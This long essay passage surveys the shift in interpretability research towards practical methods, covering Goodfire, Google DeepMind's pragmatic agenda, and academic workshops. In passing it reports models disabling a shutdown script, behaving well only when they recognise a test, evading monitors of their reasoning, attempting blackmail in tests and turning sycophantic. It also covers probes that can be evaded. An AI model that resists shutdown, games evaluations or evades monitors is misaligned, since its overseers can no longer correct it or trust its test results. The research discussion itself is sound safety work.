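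The evidence from written reasoning applies only partly to activations. In both cases, developers read an intermediate stage of the model's work, and the model can satisfy a penalty on that reading in two ways. But a model can leave a word out of its reasoning without losing anything if it didn't need the word. On hard problems it needs to write things down, and Zvi notes that Argon can often defeat monitors of its reasoning but performs worse on hard tasks when it does. A model can't leave out activations in the same way, because they are the computation. They can move to directions that the probe ignores, as in the example of W₁ and W₂, but nobody has established how much that reduces a large model's performance.

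Google's result is therefore a fair warning about penalising a model through a probe on its own activations. It applies much less to Goodfire's experiment, in which rearranging those activations earned no reward. The closest parallel there would be a model that learned to write wrong corrections that the frozen copy accepts. To look for that, people would need to check a large sample of corrections after much longer training.

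### Whether Goodfire sells this method

McGrath's main critic on the forum thought Goodfire's whole value lay in measuring misalignment with interpretability and then training against the measurement. This would make interpretability harder for everyone, because developers would be optimising models against the tools available to check them. Another commenter thought this was one of several directions and not crucial to Goodfire's profits, since none of the customer work they had seen involved training on interpretability. McGrath replied that the second commenter was correct.

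The critic wasn't persuaded, because Goodfire's marketing featured the method prominently, the essay presented it as central to the company's philosophy, and people who had worked with Goodfire had described it as important to sales. The critic also couldn't see where else the investors expected to make money, given how much of the industry's spending goes on training the leading models.

McGrath argued that the leading AI companies would be "terrible customers". Any of them would want exclusive rights, so a deal would have to be enormous to be worth making, and a price that high would give the buyer a strong reason to develop the technique itself. He added that Goodfire would struggle to install a major change to a company's training system without revealing how it worked. The critic thought this would be less difficult, because a company could add rewards based on probes in the last stages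 of training without rebuilding anything, and expected one of the leading companies to buy Goodfire eventually.

When asked why he didn't simply promise never to sell to those companies, McGrath named some things that Goodfire might want to offer them. One was monitoring, which he considered almost certainly harmless. Others were techniques that help with alignment and make models only slightly more capable, such as reducing hallucinations. Reducing hallucinations was the one application of intentional design for which Goodfire had published a full experiment, and the company might sell it to a leading developer if McGrath's safety conditions were met.

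The customer work Goodfire has made public mostly supports McGrath. Rakuten bought a filter, Baseten's customers get a monitor, and Arc and Prima Mente wanted to understand models they already had. None of this work is known to involve training a model on a probe. OpenAI later discussed buying Goodfire, as the critic had predicted, but the talks failed. The critic's case is stronger on where the company is heading, since Silico already lets subscribers change a model's training objective when they find a fault. A customer who does that with a probe on the model's own activations would be using the setup McGrath warns against.

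## Google DeepMind's turn from reverse-engineering to practical tasks

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team made several of the same choices as Goodfire, although unlike Goodfire it has no customers to satisfy. On 1 December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which they gave up the team's goal of near-complete reverse-engineering, which means working out, part by part, how a network computes its answers. The team would now choose problems that matter for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and judge its work by measurable results. It called this approach pragmatic interpretability and encouraged researchers in companies and universities to adopt it.

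Before the December post, Nanda had told Robert Wiblin in a 2025 interview that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. The post gives technical reasons for doubt. SAEs still left sizeable errors when they reconstructed activations, and the errors showed no sign of going away. When researchers disabled one part of a network to see what it did, other parts often compensated, which made the result harder to interpret. Most existing methods also couldn't handle models that reasoned at length and used tools, and these models now produced the behaviour that worried people most. The team wanted ambitious research to continue as one bet among several, but thought that an additional researcher would probably achieve more with the practical approach.

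### A distant goal and a task to stand in for it

A project in this style begins with a "North Star", a distant goal such as detecting hidden aims in powerful future models. Nobody can study those models yet, so the researchers choose a proxy task they can measure on an existing model. They should ask whether success on the task would convince them that they were closer to the goal, and choose a different task if it wouldn't.

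For hidden aims, the post suggests an exercise like the one Amodei described, in which some researchers train a secret aim into a model and others try to discover it. Nanda's team admits this is an imperfect stand-in. In one version, the investigators had a dataset that included some of the documents used to train in the aim, so a sophisticated text search could find it. Researchers can also optimise a measure until it no longer tracks what it was meant to measure. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" would do very well on a test full of such admissions but miss a model that lies without saying so.

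Nanda's team prefers to find proxies in odd behaviour that turns up in real models, because artificial examples can have quirks of their own. One commenter disagreed, arguing that future systems will be expensive to evaluate, aware of their situation and possibly scheming, so a model deliberately built with these properties may be a better stand-in than any current product. Tests on today's models can't show which view is right, and the value of every proxy-task result depends on the answer.

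### Two weeks of curiosity, and the simplest method first

For projects that start from curiosity, with no task in mind, the team recommends choosing a promising subject, exploring freely for a fixed period, and then looking for a task that could show whether the findings are real. The team itself aims for two weeks of exploration, but accepts that slower kinds of research need longer. Researchers who reach the limit without finding a task can extend it once.

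In one student project, for example, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a base model with a reasoning model, which developers had trained further to work through problems in writing. They measured how far the two models' predictions differed at each token. The differences were mostly small, but large at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning "Wait", in which the model goes back over its work. When given the word "Wait", the base model could carry on quite well. This suggested that the extra training had mainly taught the model when to backtrack.

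To test the idea, the students let the base model write and used the reasoning model only to determine when to steer the base model into backtracking. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. Readers can accept that result without trusting anyone's interpretation of a feature, which is what the team wants from a proxy task.

The other rule is to try simple methods before complicated ones. Nanda's team followed it when Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to resist being switched off. The model was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and had been warned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. They rewrote the prompt to make clear that the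 shutdown took priority, and Gemini then complied every time.

They stopped there without examining any activations. The explanation may not hold for other companies' models. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

### Steering Claude when it recognises a test

The post's main example comes from Anthropic. When the company ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0 per cent. Claude had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. It was hard to fix this by making the tests more realistic, because Claude could tell when a language model had written the text, which ruled out most of the easy ways to produce them.

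A team led by Jack Lindsey used steering instead. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains that the method was simple. The researchers recorded the activations for a prompt like "you're in a test" and for another like "you are talking to a real user". Subtracting the second set of activations from the first gave a rough direction for awareness of being tested. They then subtracted a multiple of this direction from Claude's activations while it took the tests. Misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8 per cent.

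The best direction came from a single pair of prompts. SAEs did no better, although researchers had spent years on them, partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions for concepts like this one. Nanda said the field's ambitious reverse-engineering had been useless for the problem.

The 8 per cent is better evidence that the original 0 per cent was unreliable than it is of Claude's true rate of misbehaviour. The direction might also have contained something related to bad behaviour, so subtracting it could have caused some of the misalignment it seemed to reveal. Nanda's team doubts this happened but says researchers must check for it. Lindsey's group also found several directions that stopped Claude from mentioning tests without making it more likely to attempt blackmail, one of the behaviours under test. The measured rate therefore depends partly on which direction the researchers choose.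 In mid-2026, Nanda and his colleague Senthooran Rajamanoharan also reported that models may behave worse when they know they are being tested.

The Claude example also supports only half of the procedure. It is a good argument for simple methods and measurable results, but not for choosing the task first or stopping after two weeks. Lindsey's project began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks helpful for checking a result at the end but not for guiding the research, and is wary of concentrating on them too much. In another of his projects, researchers spent a month or two on the vague question "What is the Assistant?" before they found anything they could test. The post describes all this fairly, and attributes the success of Lindsey's five-person team to unusually good judgement and early access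 to new models, which most readers don't have.

### A year on sparse autoencoders

The team's other main example is its own work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024. The researchers hoped that an SAE could turn any activation into a readable list of features. They measured progress by replacing a layer's activations with the SAE's version and checking how much worse the model predicted text, for a given number of active features. They then designed SAEs that scored better on this test.

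But the team couldn't say what the better scores meant. A perfect reconstruction would have been valuable but was never likely, and no one knew how small the error had to be before an SAE became useful, or what it would be useful for. Nanda later said he hadn't learned much in the first half of that year.

He learned more once the team tested the SAEs on practical tasks. The researchers had predicted that a probe built on a few readable features would handle data unlike its training data better than an ordinary probe would, but this turned out to be mostly false. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning (removing knowledge from a model). The post mentions Goodfire's Rakuten study as a partial counterexample.

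SAEs were more useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, two researchers working with the team, were studying hallucinations when they found features that tracked whether the model could recall any facts about a person or thing. Steering with these features could make the model invent facts about something unfamiliar or answer "I don't know" to an easy question. The team concluded that SAEs are good for producing hypotheses, but that a researcher who already knows which concept to study should build a dataset for it and use a probe or a steering direction. In March 2025, the team announced that it was making SAEs a lower priority.

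AxBench, a 2025 benchmark from outside the team, supports the same conclusion. It used two of Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, to compare methods for steering a model towards a given concept and for detecting that concept in text. Prompting steered best, followed by fine-tuning. Methods that read activations did better at detection, where simply subtracting one average activation from another did very well. SAEs were not competitive at either task. Both tasks start from a concept the researcher has already named, though, so the results don't contradict the team's view that SAEs are useful for discovery.

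A company selling steering would have wanted to know this before building a product. Goodfire launched Ember, its SAE steering service, at the end of the year whose work Nanda's team later regretted.

### What the team shares with a company that has customers

In a companion post, *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?*, the Google DeepMind team says it does this work because it is highly concerned about existential risks from AGI. It wants results within about ten years, and gives particular weight to the chance that AGI will arrive in two to five. In the main post, the team denies that it needed to prove its worth to Google, and says it has plenty of freedom to pursue long-term work.

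Employees would probably say this either way, but there is other reason to believe them. Buck Shlegeris of the nonprofit Redwood Research and the academic Stephen Casper, who had no product to sell, had made similar arguments earlier. The examples, such as explaining why Gemini disabled a shutdown script in an artificial test, also have little obvious sales value. Google did benefit from some of the team's work, however, since several of the post's authors also developed the probes that protect Gemini.

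The team's habits resemble those of a company with demanding customers. Both need to compare an interpretability method with the simplest alternative, can make do with a partial understanding, and may stop investigating early. Nanda's team stopped once a better prompt made Gemini comply, much as a company would once its chatbot no longer misbehaved.

The main difference is what counts as success. A customer is satisfied if a monitor catches attacks at an acceptable price. Nanda's team would still have to ask whether they had learned anything about future models, and drop the task if they hadn't. The researchers therefore reject the label "applied interpretability", which they reserve for work whose goal is a present-day task. They still like applied work, and in the companion post they welcome methods that real users adopt in production, even without a clear link to AGI, because users provide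 such good feedback.

The team was also free to write about a disappointing year, because it had no customers who might object. Sales can't be the only explanation for the field's move towards simple methods and practical tests, because this team made the same move without customers, after its own research disappointed it.

### In defence of curiosity

David Bau, who leads the academic project behind NDIF, answered the post in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) with a story about Venetian glassmakers. He first told it that December at a workshop at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. By 1600, craftsmen on the island of Murano were grinding their fine glass into spectacles. Bau compares this work to pragmatic interpretability. In 1608 a Dutch spectacle-maker tried to patent a spyglass. Galileo heard about it the next year, built his own, and soon raised the magnification from three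 times to twenty. He showed Venice's senators ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye, and the senators doubled his salary.

Galileo then pointed his telescope at the sky, with no practical reason to do so, and saw moons around Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity because it gives people an example of rational thought other than themselves, and one they can take apart. He wants researchers to ask what thinking, belief and meaning are, even if the answers have no use.

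A reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, because he had long been working on the great scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed and revised the text. The correction makes Bau's position easier to reconcile with Nanda's, since Galileo had an important question and got a clear answer. Bau's story also makes commerce look better than he may have intended, because the spectacle trade supplied the glass and a military use raised Galileo's pay. The important thing was that nobody stopped Galileo from using the instrument for other purposes.

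Nanda's team accepts that the biggest discoveries may come from undirected research, and its members disagree about how much of it there should be. The team argues that most interpretability researchers already prefer to follow their curiosity, so the field needs more people doing directed research. This argument rests on an impression rather than a count, and the team concedes that it can't easily tell how many people are really attempting full reverse-engineering.

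Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, made a related objection in the comments. He thought that planning around impact, comparative advantage and results within ten years would steer people away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. Rohin Shah, a colleague of Nanda's at Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of the world's progress is incremental. On that view, anyone who thinks small steps can make AI safer should usually take them.

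After a long exchange, Ngo and Shah found that they disagreed less than it first appeared. Ngo did not think humanity was doomed without a deep theory of intelligence. He distinguished engineering, which might reduce the danger if people are lucky, from science, which could tell them in advance that a method will work. He preferred not to rely on luck, and worried that a project to stop models behaving differently in tests could mainly produce evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. Shah was content with methods that substantially reduce the expected risk, even if nobody can be certain beforehand that they will work. He also pointed out that Ngo's "engineering" includes much of what universities call science.

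Their underlying disagreement is about how hard it will be to make AI safe, and the history of science can't resolve it. Newton and Darwin are also examples selected for their success, and a fair test would have to include all the curious people who found nothing.

### When the measure replaces the explanation

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post by yogesh, raises a problem closer to the one that customers create. Interpretability research can be judged by whether it has revealed something true about a model or by whether it has improved some outcome. Pragmatic researchers say they care about both, but outcomes are easier to see, so improving a metric gradually becomes the only kind of progress that anyone recognises. Interpretability methods are also at a disadvantage when judged by outcomes, because working with activations takes more effort than prompting. The research that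 survives is whatever outperformed prompting, and it may not have taught researchers anything about the model.

As an example, yogesh points to natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026. They use one language model to describe another's activations in ordinary English. Anthropic warned that the describing model could report structure that isn't in the activations, and that researchers can't trace a statement to the part of an activation that produced it. Such a tool could be useful even if its explanations are unreliable.

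Nanda's team had anticipated part of this criticism. A proxy task can test understanding directly, for instance by asking researchers to predict which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving someone. A planted aim would be a good test for Anthropic's tool, since investigators could compare its descriptions with an answer they already knew. The team also says that new methods have to beat simple alternatives such as prompting, but a new explanation that matters for safety only has to make correct, non-trivial predictions. Yet yogesh's criticism still applies in part, because the programme would exclude a true explanation with no apparent relevance to safety, and Ngo had argued that people often can't tell in advance how a discovery will be relevant.

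Ambitious interpretability might one day guarantee that an AI is honestly reporting its beliefs. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* asks whether the pragmatic kind can do more than make other safety methods somewhat better. Google DeepMind's companion post largely concedes the point. It describes interpretability as good at producing qualitative insights but weak at being complete or precise, and gives up trying to prove that a model is safe in favour of investigating particular incidents. For example, if a model put a security hole in important software, researchers would try to establish whether it was scheming or confused, because the two call for very different responses.

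Barez, Wu and colleagues' *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey published almost a year later, treats the two approaches as suited to different purposes. It recommends pragmatic work to teams that want safety measures soon, and ambitious work to those who want a long-term guarantee that harmful behaviour is absent. It rates pragmatic methods high for use on large models and medium for resistance to a deceptive model. Ambitious methods get a low rating for use on large models and a high one for resistance to deception. These ratings are judgements, and the high rating for ambitious methods reflects hope more than demonstrated results, because most results from ambitious work still come from small, controlled settings. Barez and colleagues don't think technical research can settle how to divide money and people between the approaches.

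### Whether the change came late, and what followed

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thanked Nanda for changing course publicly when most people do so quietly, but he thought the failure was foreseeable. He had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved problems in machine-learning safety, and he blamed its long dominance partly on a culture of "genius worship" around Olah.

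Hendrycks is probably right about the SAE work. Nanda's team could have tested SAEs on practical tasks at the start of 2024, and the team admits it made significant mistakes. He is less convincing about the programme as a whole. Before 2025, researchers had seen little more than hints of models behaving differently in tests, so they could not have used Claude's behaviour as a proxy task. Researchers also solved the shutdown puzzle by reading the model's reasoning, which is possible only with a model that reasons in writing.

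The team has kept to its plan. Its clearest practical success is the set of probes now running on Gemini, and it has also published a series of informal updates. In one, Josh Engels and colleagues found that extremely simple AI agents could reliably discover interesting differences in behaviour between two models. In another, *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, the team studied which stage of training gives Gemini the traits that matter for safety. The researchers took a version that had only been pretrained on large amounts of data and gave it supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns from example responses. Pretraining and SFT seemed to account for most of the traits, with little contribution from later reinforcement learning. The team had expected otherwise, and warned that the result might not hold for other companies' models or for future versions of Gemini.

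This is useful because it suggests where to look when Gemini behaves badly, and in the next update the team considered filtering the examples used for fine-tuning. But it is far from explaining how a network computes its answers. The updates come from the "Language Model Interpretability team". The absence of "mechanistic" suits the team's scope, which now includes any work on understanding models or using their internals.

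A year of this work supports the team's claim that the practical approach produces usable results quickly. A year is too short to tell whether the ambitious approach would have produced less, since that research was never likely to produce results so quickly. The team still provides tools for people who want to try the ambitious approach. Three weeks after the December post, it announced Gemma Scope 2, a free collection of SAEs and related tools for Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models.

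## The Actionable Interpretability workshop and other venues for applied work

About five months before Nanda's team announced its change of strategy, a group of mostly academic researchers ran a workshop where they asked for many of the same things. A workshop is a short meeting attached to a large conference, with its own organisers, call for papers and reviewers. Doctoral students need accepted papers to get jobs, so if reviewers start asking how a method compares with prompting, students have a reason to make the comparison whether or not customers want it.

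### The 2025 call and the accepted papers

The Workshop on Actionable Interpretability took place in July 2025 at ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Its organisers listed six topics. They wanted applications to problems such as hallucinations and bias, including in healthcare, finance and cybersecurity, and comparisons between interpretability methods and alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning. They also asked for model designs based on interpretability findings, studies of long reasoning and conversations, and ways to measure a finding's practical effect, particularly in large models and production systems. The last topic was criticism, and they said they would consider papers arguing that actionability shouldn't be a goal at all.

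Authors could submit new work to a workshop track, in papers of up to eight pages, or four for a short paper. Reviewers didn't know who had written the papers, and authors couldn't respond to the reviews before the decision. These papers didn't count as formal publications, so their authors could still submit them elsewhere. A second track was for papers that ICML's main conference had already accepted, and the organisers checked only whether these suited the theme.

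These rules made it easy to take part, but they limit how much one can learn from the programme about the workshop's influence. Papers in the second track were written for other reviewers, who had not been told to ask about actionability.

The Workshop on Actionable Interpretability (2025) accepted 82 posters. Steering appears in 11 of the titles, SAEs in eight, and probes and unlearning in four each. The applications include patient monitoring, recommender systems and a model for radiology. The posters also included the monitoring study *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* and a study on probing and steering models' awareness of being tested. That awareness became a practical problem for Anthropic with Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year.

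Some posters tested the field's own methods. One reported reliability problems with steering, and another introduced MIB, a benchmark for comparing ways of finding circuits. Others, such as one on how a transformer's top few predictions become fixed in order, look from their titles like ordinary basic research. No title indicates an argument against actionability. Titles are weak evidence of a paper's contents, but these suggest that the organisers interpreted their theme broadly.

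The audience had mixed feelings about the theme too. According to one participant, someone asked the closing panel how to persuade other fields that interpretability was useful. A panellist replied that people who didn't believe in scientific understanding could "go add more GPUs or something". The audience applauded, and then every panellist admitted that the matter was more complicated.

In 2026 the workshop moved to COLM, a conference on language models, and was scheduled for 9 October in San Francisco. According to the web page for the Workshop on Actionable Interpretability (2026), contributions should "move beyond theoretical analysis" and demonstrate concrete improvements in alignment, robustness or real applications. The page also raises the difficulty of turning research into action. The move probably favoured work on language models, whereas the 2025 posters had also covered X-rays,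 speech and image generation.

### A definition of actionable research

All seven organisers of the 2026 workshop also co-wrote *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad et al.), a position paper with 12 authors that proposes a standard for the field. ICML accepted it for its 2026 conference.

Orgad and colleagues call interpretability work actionable if its insights about a model guide actions towards goals outside interpretability. An insight can be a finding, an explanation or a method. An action is a decision that people would not have made without the insight, such as removing some of the training data, sending a doubtful answer to a human, or writing a regulation differently.

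They rate work on two scales. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers specify the action, from a vague remark that the work "could inform safety research" to full instructions with code. Validation is how well someone has tested whether the action helps.

Work at the bottom of both scales recommends no particular action. Orgad and colleagues' example is a 2021 study led by Mor Geva, who also co-wrote their paper. It describes certain layers of a language model as a memory, in which one set of weights recognises a pattern in the text and another adds the information associated with it. The study changed how researchers thought about these layers but gave developers nothing specific to do.

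Other work is concrete but untested. Orgad and colleagues include here the proposals for verifying scientific models, along with proposals for training and running models more efficiently. Actions that researchers have both specified and tested rank highest. In 2022, for example, Kevin Meng and colleagues used the memory theory to edit individual facts in a language model without retraining the whole model. No study can be both vague and well validated, because researchers have to specify an action before they can test it.

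The editing method came only a year after the memory study it was based on, yet a reviewer who applied the two scales in 2021 would have put Geva's study at the bottom. The scales measure how close a finding is to being used, which can be very different from how much it will eventually matter, so the low rating wouldn't make them wrong. Orgad and colleagues call exploratory work of this kind essential. In their companion post, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026), they say most existing work is low on both scales, but they don't give a count.

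A robotics example shows what they hope for. Researchers used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a model's behaviour, to find the human demonstrations that made a robot perform worse. After removing them, they matched or beat the best previous results with only 33 per cent of the original data. That result is valuable even to someone who doesn't care how the robot's network works.

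### The checklist, applied to a commercial study

Orgad and colleagues end with a six-step checklist for researchers. Goodfire's work for Rakuten, which filtered personal data out of customers' messages, is a good test of the checklist because a company took notice of the result.

| Step | The Rakuten study |
|---|---|
| Define a clear goal | Remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses |
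| Identify the audience | Engineers who run Rakuten's AI agents |
| Propose a concrete action | Filter each message before processing it further |
| Carry out the action and measure its effect | Tested on real messages, then deployed |
| Use realistic settings | Real English and Japanese messages, although the probe reads a fairly small model |
| Judge success against standard methods, and check for generality, side effects and useful explanations | Far better than prompting the same model, roughly level with a small fine-tuned model, and no published explanation of the features |

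The study does well on the checklist, and better than most academic work would. It falls short mainly on explanation, the original purpose of interpretability. One item on the checklist is an explanation that is useful to the intended audience, but Rakuten's engineers may not have needed one.

The definition is harder to satisfy than the checklist because it requires a decision that people would not have made without the insight. Rakuten would presumably have filtered personal data anyway, so on a strict reading, interpretability affected only the choice of filter. On a looser reading, choosing the cheaper filter is a decision that the research made possible. Orgad and colleagues' examples suggest the looser reading, since someone who edits a fact in a model could often have achieved much the same result by retraining it.

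Their more detailed criteria require evidence beyond a good result. When researchers claim that a component causes a behaviour, changing the component should change that behaviour without changing others. A finding should also hold for other random seeds, model designs and sizes. If an explanation is meant to help people, researchers should measure whether people work better with it. These tests would catch many false explanations that happened to accompany a useful tool, but a company would have to spend time on the tests after its customer was already satisfied.

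Orgad and colleagues particularly object to "grading on a curve", meaning comparing interpretability methods only with one another. They want to know, for instance, whether steering with an SAE improves a model's refusals more than a carefully written prompt or a little fine-tuning. Nanda's team and Goodfire's better-informed customers apply the same standard.

### Why applied work was unpopular, and who objected

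Orgad and colleagues blame the shortage of applied work partly on reviewers who dismiss it as "merely engineering". A researcher who spends a year making a method work on a real system may therefore get less credit than one who spends it inventing another method. They say the same happens elsewhere in machine learning, but researchers there at least have to show that a new method works on benchmarks. Image researchers, for example, moved from recognising handwritten digits to recognising thousands of kinds of object in photographs. Interpretability has had no agreed measure of that kind.

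The paper also points to two practical barriers. Using these methods takes specialised knowledge of a model's internals, and most methods need access to weights that the leading companies keep private. Goodfire earns money from both, by sending experts into customers' codebases and by working on models that outsiders can't see. A company can therefore supply some of what the paper asks for, but it has no commercial reason to remove the barriers for everyone else.

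For 21.8 per cent of submissions to the 2025 workshop, at least one reviewer explicitly said that the work was not actionable enough. Poster numbers run up to 160, so if there were about that many submissions, reviewers flagged roughly 35.

The 21.8 per cent figure is only a rough measure. A single reviewer's complaint was enough to flag a paper, and flagged papers were not necessarily rejected. Reviewers may also have said nothing about the same weakness in some of the other 78.2 per cent. Researchers chose to submit these papers to a workshop with "actionable" in its name, so the proportion that would be flagged across the whole field is probably higher.

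Orgad and colleagues consider three objections. One comes from researchers such as Bau, who think interpretability should be basic science because nobody can predict which findings will be useful. Orgad and colleagues reply that they don't disagree, and that they want researchers to keep track of actionability without requiring every study to have it. This reply is only partly convincing, because they also want actionability to be a core criterion for evaluating research. A reviewer with 20 papers and room for 10 will use that criterion to reject some of them. A journal or conference could avoid this by reserving places for exploratory work, but the paper doesn't propose doing so.

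A second objection comes from people who think AI safety is the only goal that matters. Some of them worry that interpretability could also make models more capable, and so more dangerous. Orgad and colleagues prefer a broader standard that includes both safety and performance, because they care about everyone who uses or is affected by a model. They don't say how to handle a finding that improves performance but reduces safety. Companies face this question in practice, as McGrath's discussion of what Goodfire might sell to leading developers showed.

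The third objection is that actionable interpretability may not be achievable. Orgad and colleagues concede that many lines of research lack decisive evidence that they beat simpler methods for little extra effort. In response, they point to the successful examples, note that models in their current form are only about five years old, and recommend proper baselines to win over sceptics. The last response is the strongest, because comparison with baselines could also show that the sceptics are right about a particular method.

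### A rival diagnosis at the same conference

ICML 2026 also accepted the position paper *Position*, in which Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) agree that explanations of AI models rarely influence anyone's work but reach a different conclusion. They blame the habit of inventing methods before anyone has defined what an explanation should do, who needs it and how to tell whether it is correct. They want the field to settle these questions first.

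A review of 617 papers on explaining AI models, drawn from the 2023 and 2024 editions of three leading conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR), used Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer 20 questions about each paper. It found that 77 per cent presented new methods, but only 11 per cent formally defined the goal of an explanation and 11 per cent included a study with users.

In the same count, 76 per cent of papers demonstrated or discussed a concrete practical impact. This could be consistent with Orgad and colleagues' view that most work isn't actionable, if most of those papers only discussed an impact. "Demonstrated or discussed" covers both ends of their validation scale. A paper that fixes a fault in a deployed model would count, and so might one that only describes how its method could help doctors.

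The figures are also approximate. The researchers checked 25 of Gemini's answers by hand and agreed with 22. With a sample that small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 96 per cent.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used these methods. About 44 per cent said the methods had helped significantly and another 32 per cent said moderately, yet 44 per cent also said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation. As reasons for choosing a method, 53 per cent cited ease of implementation and only 29 per cent cited rigorous research. People who had found explanations useful were probably more likely to answer, as the researchers acknowledge. Even so, the results together are a reason not to treat users' satisfaction as proof that an explanation is correct.

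It should also worry advocates of actionability, because a decision based on an explanation isn't necessarily an improvement if the user can't tell a good explanation from a bad one. Orgad and colleagues address this by asking for measured results in their validation scale. Moshkovitz and colleagues would reply that measurements don't amount to a science if every team defines success differently. The two programmes could easily coexist, but a young researcher following the first would spend the next year testing an existing method on a real problem, while one following the second would spend it working out what the method is supposed to establish.

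Moshkovitz and colleagues criticise methods that their inventors say will help someone, but exempt research on models' internals that aims only at scientific understanding. Their criticism therefore applies more to a company's product than to a study like *Toy Models of Superposition*.

### The mechanistic interpretability workshops

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, a larger series, has kept a wider scope. The first workshop, at ICML in 2024, received more than 140 papers. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that the second, at NeurIPS in 2025, had more than 600 attendees. Researchers in the field had until recently shared most of their work on blogs and forums, so this was a quick move into academic venues.

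Before the 2025 deadline, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's organisers asked in their *Reminder* (2025) for any work that improved people's ability to understand models, including replications, critiques, software and teaching materials. Authors didn't have to show a use for their work. Honest papers with inconclusive results were welcome, but the organisers warned that they would reject papers that played down or left out significant limitations. Reviewers would also consider whether others could reproduce the results.

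These requirements concern whether a claim is true and whether others can check it, more than whether it is useful, so a study with no practical value can meet them completely. Applied work can also meet them, but a company that keeps its customer's data and model private will find it harder.

For the third workshop, at ICML in Seoul in July 2026, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno planned the programme around the debate between pragmatic and ambitious approaches. Nanda, who had started much of that debate, was one of the six organisers. The others came from four universities and Poseidon Research. *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2026) invited work on methods, tools, applications, evaluation and theory, including papers still under review elsewhere.

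The website of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2026) lists "dedicated startups" alongside academic, corporate and independent researchers as part of the field. Companies had become a normal part of the community, but the organisers did not require participants to do the kind of work companies do. Researchers who reverse-engineered small networks could still present their results to a large audience.

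Older and newer venues also left room for work without an application. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2026) invited studies of models on simplified or formal languages, and design changes that would make models easier to interpret. The Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics (IPAM) at the University of California, Los Angeles, held a five-day meeting on theory from 31 August 2026. Its announcement, *Foundations of Interpretability*, warned that even an untrained model can produce explanations that look compelling and reveal nothing. This warning equally supports theoretical work and the practical tests that Orgad and colleagues want.

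### A meeting organised by Goodfire and Anthropic

In August 2025, Goodfire and Anthropic brought academic and company researchers together at a meeting called "Interpretability: the next 5 years". Goodfire sells interpretability and Anthropic is one of its investors, so companies with a financial interest chose the subject of the discussion. Mechanistic interpretability researchers had held invitation-only workshops before, but the first ones took place before anyone was selling the results.

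The organisers invited participants to write short papers. Christopher Potts, who studies language and AI at Stanford, publicly posted a draft of his, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025). The paper answers the criticisms he hears most often and is itself somewhat critical of the field.

To people who think neural networks are too complicated to understand, Potts replies that biologists study much less convenient systems, whereas researchers built neural networks and can inspect every part. To people who think understanding is overrated, he replies that engineers rely on theories, as when they design a building to withstand wind. Other critics argue that simple systems given more computation always overtake systems built around human knowledge. Potts replies that improvements based on interpretability don't have to build in such knowledge. For example, transformers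 struggled with long texts, and making the original method larger would not have been enough to fix this. Researchers studied how the models represented word order and designed methods that worked at greater lengths.

His reply to the complaint that interpretability hasn't improved models depends on a broad definition of the field. He counts nearly any careful analysis of how networks behave, including informal work by people who wouldn't call themselves interpretability researchers. By that definition, interpretability has obviously contributed to AI. But the definition is too broad to help a customer decide whether specialised tools such as SAEs are worth paying for when an ordinary engineer can also run experiments and look at the results.

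Potts considers the criticism about safety the most serious. His example is a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that became extremely sycophantic. OpenAI noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's instructions. As far as is publicly known, nobody diagnosed it by finding a circuit or using activations. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would first invest heavily in adversarial testing and treat interpretability as a long-term investment.

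Only weeks later, Anthropic weakened this criticism by steering Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations. The steering helped show that the model's good results on a safety test were unreliable, which additional ordinary testing might not have revealed. Orgad and colleagues list Anthropic's audit of the model among the validated successes. But the steering was still used to improve behavioural testing, which is close to the role Potts had suggested.

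Potts recommends deeper theory, analyses of things people care about, more concrete improvements to models, and less concentration on AI safety. The analyses and model improvements would suit Goodfire's business, while deeper theory would mostly benefit other researchers. The advice about safety is awkward for the two hosts, which both describe safety as central to their purpose. Potts's draft shows that an academic could accept the hosts' invitation and publicly disagree with them, though one participant's draft can't show how they influenced the discussion.

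### ACL's industry track

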